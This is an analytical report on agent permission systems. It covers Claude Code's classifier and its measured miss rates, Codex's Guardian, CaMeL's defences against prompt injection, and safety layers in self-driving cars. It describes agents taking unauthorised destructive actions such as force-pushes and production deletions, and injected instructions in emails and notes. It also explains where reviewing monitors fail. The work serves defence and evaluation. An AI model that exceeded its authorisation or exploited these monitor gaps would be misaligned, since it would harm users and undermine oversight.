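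Anthropic has since given the classifier some additional information. For example, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and gives the classifier the result.

### Which parts are enforced

The steps look like one permission system, but they provide different guarantees:

| Part | What determines the outcome | What holds whatever the models output |
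|---|---|---|
| Deny rules | Code | A call that matches the written pattern does not run |
| Read-only allowlist | Code | Calls approved at this step cannot change anything |
| Free edits | Code | Edits approved at this step stay inside the project |
| Classifier | A trained model | A call that reaches the classifier does not run without its approval |
| Stop after repeated refusals | Code that counts the classifier's refusals | An interactive session returns to human approval after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total |
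| "Hard deny" rules | A trained model reading written rules | Nothing beyond the classifier row |

The stop after repeated refusals limits how long an agent can keep trying, but harmful calls that the classifier approves don't count toward the limit. In March, reaching the limit also ended runs that had no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such runs now continue after the refusal, so the stop no longer applies to them.

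Claude Code's built-in "hard deny" covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere they should not go, and a user's approval is not supposed to override it. But Anthropic's configuration guide describes hard denies as prose that the classifier reads. The rule therefore has no effect if the classifier fails to recognise that a command would leak data, for example by mistaking it for a routine upload.

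The similarly named setting `permissions.deny` instead blocks matching calls before the classifier runs, and no message from the user can override it. It matches the command's text, so it has the same weakness as Codex's rule against `git push`.

Claude Code also relies on the classifier to enforce instructions given in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. Under this system, a second model would have checked the agent's actions against Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens the history. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

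### The March error rates

Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions when it described the design:

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

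Stage 2 makes auto mode tolerable to use by reducing false alarms on the staff's tool calls from roughly 850 to 40. But it also approves some dangerous actions that stage 1 had caught, which raises the misses on the synthetic set from 18 to 57.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". The sample is small, with about nine misses in 52 overeager actions, so the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic attempts is only 4.4% to 7.3%, but those attempts may not resemble what agents do by themselves.

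The interval accounts only for chance. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune stage 1 and choose the classifier's input, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 tool calls are dangerous (an invented figure) and that the classifier misses 17% of them. It would stop about 17 and let 3 through, or between 2 and 6 across the confidence interval. It would also block about 40 harmless calls, so roughly 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. A user who saw mostly mistaken refusals might learn to override them, a new form of approval fatigue.

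The stop after three refusals adds limited protection because a dangerous command can get through before the third refusal. Suppose an agent tries three versions of the same dangerous command. If the classifier's errors are independent, it refuses all three with probability 0.83³, or about 57%, so at least one version runs in the other 43% of cases. If the classifier makes the same judgment every time, the chance that the command runs stays at 17%.

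In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent might then force-push, overwriting the branch's history on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push but treats the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

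Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Its August study examined how many people review actions that way.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

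The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped the command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

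Adding the tester's judgment to the classifier's would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because a careful reader should have refused every planted command. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. Developers at their own machines might be more careful, so 13.6% may understate how well they do.

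The comparison also favours the classifier because the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas its known weakness is judging actions that might or might not fall within a vague request. The post gives no false alarm rate for this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The results come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

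### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

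These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the gap could arise just because the two modes' sessions are flagged at different rates. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, and 6 in each contain severe harm. If the safety systems flag 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 6% and 2.4% even though both modes are equally safe.

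Users also chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The grader was a model, and its errors could differ between the two groups. The result fits the study of testers, but it can't show by itself that auto mode caused the lower rate.

### Outside tests

Outside tests have given very different rates, depending on what they measured. Anthropic reports that after work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, so the test could show almost no benefit from auto mode.

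According to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger later reported that attacks on auto mode succeeded in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs. These samples are too small to estimate a general success rate, but they show that some attacks can succeed.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the March version on requests they had deliberately made unclear about the target or the acceptable risk. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they chose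 the requests to be ambiguous.

The classifier is also limited by what it can read. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a common command for deleting old build files and recompiling the program. What it deletes depends on a separate file called a Makefile, so it can remove only build files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A classifier that receives only the command's text cannot tell these cases apart.

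Wu and colleagues built an alternative that first runs each command in a container, an isolated copy of the working environment. Ordinary code records which files changed and which network connections the command tried to make. A model reads this record and approves or rejects the result, and a rejection restores the earlier state. The method cannot undo a command's effects outside the container, so the researchers cut off network access.

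They compared auto mode with their own method inside Claude Code, using the same agent and the same OpenAI model as the approver. On 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with their method. On 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9% with their method. Because the approver was an OpenAI model, these figures compare the designs and do not measure the classifier that Anthropic runs.

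A stricter prompt would not have closed this gap. Without the report, an approver that read the whole conversation in the researchers' own scaffold blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them.

### Codex's Guardian

Guardian, the reviewing model in Codex's Auto-review feature, has the same role as Claude Code's classifier but handles far fewer actions. It reviews only calls that would otherwise need a user's approval, mainly requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Guardian reviewed the other 720 and refused 7. After 4 of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

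The sandbox limits the damage from those 9,280 actions no matter how poorly Guardian performs. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode. Without the sandbox, a harmful shell command that the classifier approves can access anything the user's account can.

The two companies also made opposite choices about input. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Guardian receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning. Guardian can therefore check where a job name came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent might have written to influence it.

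Trębacz and colleagues report that Guardian caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three attack categories. With further categories included, such as destructive deletions, it caught 90.2% of the injections, although the researchers consider many of the additional misses too minor to need blocking. Guardian's miss rate of about 10% on overeager actions is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the companies used different test sets and Anthropic's 52 cases were real.

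Hand-written code limits Codex's Guardian model much as it limits Claude Code's classifier. Codex stops the agent's turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. In the first version, described in the code change *Add guardian approval MVP*, Codex approved an action only if Guardian gave it a risk score below 80. The threshold was exact, but the score came from a trained model, so the rule could not be more reliable than the score. Both Codex and Claude Code refuse the call when the reviewing model returns no usable verdict.

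### What changes when the check is a model

Unlike a person, the classifier does not get tired. It also interrupts the user far less often, so users have much less reason to switch the checks off. But a person may know things that are not in the conversation, such as that a similarly named job belongs to a colleague. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

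Unlike code, the classifier can apply rules that depend on meaning, such as "delete only what the user asked you to delete", but it cannot guarantee that it will apply them correctly. If both models fail, only the deny rules, the sandbox and the limits on the agent's credentials still restrict what the agent can do. Trębacz and colleagues similarly write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

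The two models' failures also may not be independent. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in one task out of 1,000, and the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions on average. If the failures were independent, one harmful action would get through in about 5,900 tasks. But a vague request such as "clean up the PR" can mislead both models. If the agent's mistakes occur mainly on such requests, the relevant miss rate could be much closer to the 70% that Ji and colleagues measured. At that rate, one harmful action would get through in about 1,400 tasks.

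The measurements also go out of date. Claude Code's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers do the review instead. A company that tested auto mode in the spring would have to test it again. Rules that code can check without a classifier, such as rules about where data came from, avoid this problem.

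## CaMeL: letting code decide what untrusted data can do

CaMeL is an agent design whose main safeguard is a set of rules about where data came from and who may receive it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Language models still plan the work and read the documents, but none of them has to recognise a prompt injection. Claude Code, by contrast, relies on a classifier to recognise dangerous commands.

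### Two models and a controller

CaMeL builds on a proposal in Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). An ordinary assistant puts the user's request and the text of an incoming email into the same input, and nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow the request without also following instructions in the email. Willison therefore proposed dividing the work between two models. The *privileged model* receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes material between them.

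When a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and shows it to the user on the privileged model's instruction. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so a sentence in the email such as "delete all of my emails" reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything.

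Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that an attacker who can no longer choose which tools run can still change the data that goes into them. Willison (2025) acknowledges this further gap in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

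### Sending Bob a document

Their example is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a small program before any model reads the notes. In simplified form:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
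name     = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A hand-written interpreter runs the program line by line. Each `extract` line calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a specified type, such as an email address.

Suppose an attacker has added a false address for Bob to the notes. The quarantined model may well return it. With the two-model pattern alone, the program would then run as written and send the document to the attacker.

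CaMeL's interpreter also attaches a record called a *capability* to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it lists the value's sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values depends on their records too. For this request, the records might look like this:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `address` | The meeting notes, through the quarantined model | People with access to the notes |
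| `name` | The meeting notes, through the quarantined model | People with access to the notes |
| `document` | The user's drive, under a name taken from the notes | The user and bob@example.com |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the call and the records of its arguments. A policy for sending email could follow these rules:

```
allow   if the user supplied the address
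allow   if the address is among the attachment's permitted readers
otherwise refuse, or ask the user
```

Bob's real address passes because he is already allowed to read the document. The planted address came from the notes and does not belong to a permitted reader, so the email does not go out unless the user approves it. The policy does not depend on whether the notes look suspicious.

The policy would also stop a legitimate email if nobody had yet shared the document with Bob. His real address and the planted one would come from the same source, and neither would have permission to read the document, so the code could not tell them apart. The task would then fail unless someone confirmed the address.

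### What the design guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, separate CaMeL's guarantee into control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order, and policies on the data. With π for the program:

```
π ~ p_θ( · | request, tool descriptions)

control flow:  whatever the documents contain and the quarantined
               model outputs, the tool calls follow a path written in π

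policies:      whatever either model outputs, every tool call
               that runs satisfies the written policies
```

The documents do not appear in the first line, so they cannot add a step to the program. But they can influence which step comes next if the program contains a branch, such as "if the meeting is cancelled, email the client".

The control-flow guarantee prevents the documents from altering the program, but the model that writes the program can still make mistakes. If the privileged model misunderstands the request and writes a loop that emails the whole team, the interpreter runs the loop unless a policy forbids it. The policies meet the stricter test for enforcement because they apply to any program the model might write.

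In the example, the parts of the task have different statuses:

| Property | Status |
|---|---|
| The notes cannot add a tool call | Enforced, once the program exists |
| The document goes only to a permitted reader or an address the user supplied or approved | Enforced, if someone has written that policy |
| The program does what the user meant | Requested, in the user's message |
| The extracted document name is the right one | Requested, in the `extract` call |
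| What to do if the notes name two documents | Left open, unless the program covers it |

A wrongly extracted value can therefore cause harm without breaking any rules. If the quarantined model returns the name of an early draft that Bob is also allowed to read, Bob gets the wrong draft. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to a manager. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, though not who receives it.

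The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, because the privileged model reads it directly. It further assumes that the tool descriptions are honest, that the developer labels each tool's output correctly, and that the interpreter keeps accurate records through every line of the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports cases where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a value's origin. It also notes that CaMeL has no proof of soundness, and that the CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Until someone closes those gaps, the policy guarantee is a more accurate description of CaMeL's design than of its released code.

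### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, with 35 attacker goals hidden as instructions in tool results. The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reports that the design completed 67% of the tasks. The revised version, from June 2025, reports 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

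Later reruns by other researchers found lower completion rates with the policies switched on:

| Tasks | Model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 banking tasks, three runs each (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| 16 banking tasks, three runs each (Garby and colleagues) | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| All 97 tasks (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |

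*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a still lower figure for an adapted version of CaMeL's code, 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. All of these researchers were presenting alternatives or extensions to CaMeL, and the banking results rest on only 16 tasks. Even so, the results make it hard to accept the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL's task performance is "comparable" to that of an undefended agent, at least with strict policies.

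The reruns suggest two separate drawbacks. One is that CaMeL plans before reading anything. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 tasks failed both with CaMeL and with their extension of it because the program did not do what the user wanted. This drawback is smaller with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies in a multi-agent system on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

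The policies also block some legitimate tasks, and a better planner may not help much with this. If a task requires paying a bill whose account number is in a file, a rule against paying untrusted account numbers blocks the payment however good the program is. GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 both fell to 18 of 48 tasks. A benchmark may exaggerate this problem, because a real product could ask the user instead of failing.

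The policies also had less measurable effect in these tests than the plan did. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. Planning first is generally enough to stop these attacks, so only the other 47 combinations depend on the policies. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with the policies off, and none succeeded in 588 with them on.

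On those numbers, switching the policies off would double the number of completed banking tasks, but it would also remove a protection meant for attackers who keep trying. Tests on fixed, public attacks are weak evidence that a recent model can do without CaMeL against such attackers. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any defence, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the result as general robustness, and cite a large competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

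### Objections and replies

In a passage that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper concedes two of the main objections: users have to specify and maintain security policies, and balancing security against "user fatigue" is hard. An office assistant needs a rule for every tool that can send, share, pay or delete, and a missing rule leaves the data unprotected at that tool. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect large companies with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. They propose shared rule libraries and three levels of risk, with the system asking the user questions only at the upper two.

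Asking users for approval less often would help, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. CaMeL's questions are at least specific, such as whether this address may receive this file. But a user who expects the email to go to Bob may approve an address beginning with "bob" without checking it carefully.

Garby and colleagues tried to avoid the questions. In their agent, Randori, the planning model can mark certain untrusted values as acceptable for a sensitive tool. It does this while writing the program, before any outside text can influence it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its rules always on, twice as many as CaMeL did with policies.

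This gain comes from giving part of the decision back to a model. The interpreter enforces the rules except where the planner has made an exception, and nothing prevents the planner from making too many. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user tells the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The CaMeL paper places that case outside what the design is meant to stop. The user has asked the agent to obey the file, so the source of an instruction no longer shows whether it reflects the user's wishes or the attacker's.

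Many tasks are also hard to plan in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on harmless tasks came from committing to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed a step the program did not contain. In other cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without adjusting for the change. Debugging is hard to plan at every step because the next thing to try depends on the last error message.

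*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the CaMeL paper, responds to this objection with an unusually hard case, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It argues that the planner can foresee most situations even though it never sees the screen. For example, a cookie banner may appear, or the browser may already be open. The planner writes a branch for each possibility, and the quarantined model reports which one applies.

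As a result, the programs are much longer, averaging 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of their steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This supports the claim that planning ahead is possible, but few users would accept losing two-fifths of an agent's successes.

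The guarantee is also weaker for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A policy can refer to the recipient of `send_email`, but `click(x, y)` may log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is at that point. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out, so their design guarantees only the control flow.

### Later designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include several of CaMeL's authors, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building narrower agents, and state one principle for all of them: after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to apply it, which leave an attacker different amounts of influence:

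| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted data can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives the results | The results themselves, but no later choice by the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any data | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document | The answer about that document |
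| Two models | The privileged model handles only the names of values | The values behind the names |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values in the program, within any policies |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model replies | The action chosen from the prompt, but not the wording of the reply |

A customer-service bot that only looks up orders or links to the password page loses very little by using the action selector. A software engineering agent has to read code and documentation that other people wrote, so it can't use the action selector, and the researchers suggest the two-model pattern instead.

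CaMeL's program is written before anything runs, so CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check every path through it and reject the program if any path leaves out a required step. Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a run cannot ensure that something good eventually happens. In a simulated security team, one rule was that every path that opens an incident ticket must later resolve it or pass it to the response team. CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe programs that the researchers wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result shows what the method adds, not how often agents need it. The check also establishes only that the program calls the tool for resolving tickets, not that the incident is over.

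Peters-Gill and colleagues examined what happens when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another. The second agent treats the message it receives as a trusted request, although the first may have copied part of it from an untrusted document. The handover loses the record of where the text came from, so even a system made entirely of CaMeL agents lacks CaMeL's guarantee. To fix this, they send instructions and data separately and keep the records attached to the data. In their tests, this reduced successful attacks from 0.2% to zero and lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

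Companies considering such a design also have to consider speed. In 2025, Tallam and Miller of the security firm SentinelAI regarded CaMeL as an academic prototype. Based on response times for GPT-4, they estimated that the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails. A smaller model could do some of that work, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that a small enough model could run on the user's own computer. The company providing the privileged model would then receive the request to send Bob a document, but not the meeting notes or the document itself.

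## Self-driving cars: hand-written rules around learned perception

Hand-written rules in a self-driving car can do harm by blocking an action as well as by allowing one. When CaMeL's interpreter blocks a tool call, the result is usually just an unsent email. But when code rejects a planned manoeuvre in a car travelling at 45 mph, the car keeps moving, and something else has to control it.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated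 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path. The woman was walking from left to right towards the car's lane, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
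|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
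| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The predictions jump around because of the rules that turned labels into paths. In outline, they were:

```
if the label has changed:            ignore all earlier positions
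if the label is "other":             assume the object stays where it is
if it is a vehicle or bicycle:       assume it follows its lane
if it is a pedestrian at a crossing: assign it a goal
if it is a pedestrian elsewhere:     assign no goal; use its earlier
                                     positions, if there are any
```

Each time the system changed the woman's label, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. After a few tenths of a second with the same label, it had enough positions to estimate her direction again, but it combined them with the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane. No rule assigned anyone the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Even the correct label would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the system to estimate her movement.

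### The wrong label and the rules that used it

The NTSB report says that developing such systems relies on machine learning, but not which modules were trained networks. By 2018, developers normally used trained networks to label objects, and the report describes what happened after labelling as design choices, so the division below between learned and hand-written parts is likely but not certain.

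The perception component detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and tracked her until the crash. It kept changing its classification of her and never labelled her as a pedestrian. Her recorded positions still contained the most important information, that something was moving steadily across the road, but the hand-written rules discarded it.

Uber had reason to expect people to cross the road outside crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally saw this happen. Uber's training prepared operators for such crossings, but its path prediction did not account for them.

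Other rules governed braking. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres caused by false alarms. After that second, the system braked hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

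The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of what these rules cost. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away. Under Uber's own limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to full strength, during which the car would have covered about 26 metres and slowed to 15 m/s:

```
stopping distance ≈ 26 m + 15² / (2 × 7) m ≈ 42 m
```

A correct prediction at that point would have let the car stop with about 6 metres to spare, ignoring processing time. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained, and braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If deceleration could have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. By then, the limit on how quickly the car could brake harder mattered more than the one-second delay.

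A hand-written rule prevented the car from braking hard in the first second of an emergency. The rule protected people from false alarms, but it also delayed braking when the alarm was real. In Tempe, it left the car travelling towards a person at 43 mph. A different rule could have treated the perception system's changing labels as a sign of uncertainty and slowed the car early.

### The layers that were missing

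The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The agency also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. People are bad at watching a system that rarely fails, much as Claude Code's users are bad at reading permission prompts that are nearly always harmless.

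The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, also found that a standard Volvo would have avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

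After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking active. It also changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake hard to soften a collision, and it removed the one-second delay. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Both the labelling and the rules had improved, so the simulation cannot show how much each contributed.

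Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the delay may still have been needed at 45 mph.

### Tesla replaces the planning code

Tesla dealt with faulty rules between perception and driving by removing most of them. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses a single neural network for city streets. In release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, Tesla describes the network as "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". The company began the rollout in late December 2023, according to its quarterly update in Shacknews' *Tesla (TSLA) Q4 2023 earnings results and conference call transcript*.

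Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the number at 330,000 lines of code on the call transcribed in Insider Monkey's *Tesla, Inc. (NASDAQ:TSLA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*. He said Tesla had previously used AI to recognise objects and now also used it to plan the path and control the vehicle. Highway driving changed later, and Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla completed the switch to an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands, only at the end of September 2024.

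InsideEVs reports that in a demonstration of version 12, the car handled roundabouts although, as Musk pointed out, the code had no line about them. At a stop sign, however, the car slowed but didn't stop, and rolled over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, cited company data showing that only 0.5% of human drivers stop fully.

A programmer can require a car to stop completely before the line at a stop sign with a few lines of code. A network trained on human driving will tend to copy what people do, including rolling through stop signs. Tesla could train on clips of the rare drivers who stop completely, but it would then have to measure how often the car did the same. To guarantee that the car always stops, the company would have to put a hand-written check back around the network.

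### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has also replaced many hand-written parts with learned ones but keeps a check between the planner and the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned components:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and identifies objects quickly.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can prompt the car to take another route even though the lane is clear.
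- A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose trajectories for the car.

The components pass each other learned numerical representations, which preserve more information than a label alone. They also produce explicit lists of objects and road features, which engineers and other software can inspect. A separate onboard layer then checks each proposed trajectory.

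Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that layer as "AI-based" but also as a "hard backstop", which makes it sound like an agent's permission check. The layer tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. Waymo does not explain which decisions come from written rules, so outsiders cannot tell which of the layer's limits would pass the worst-case test.

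Even a check written entirely by hand would depend on learned perception:

```
the code can check:     the planned path crosses no object in list O
the passenger needs:    the car hits nothing
```

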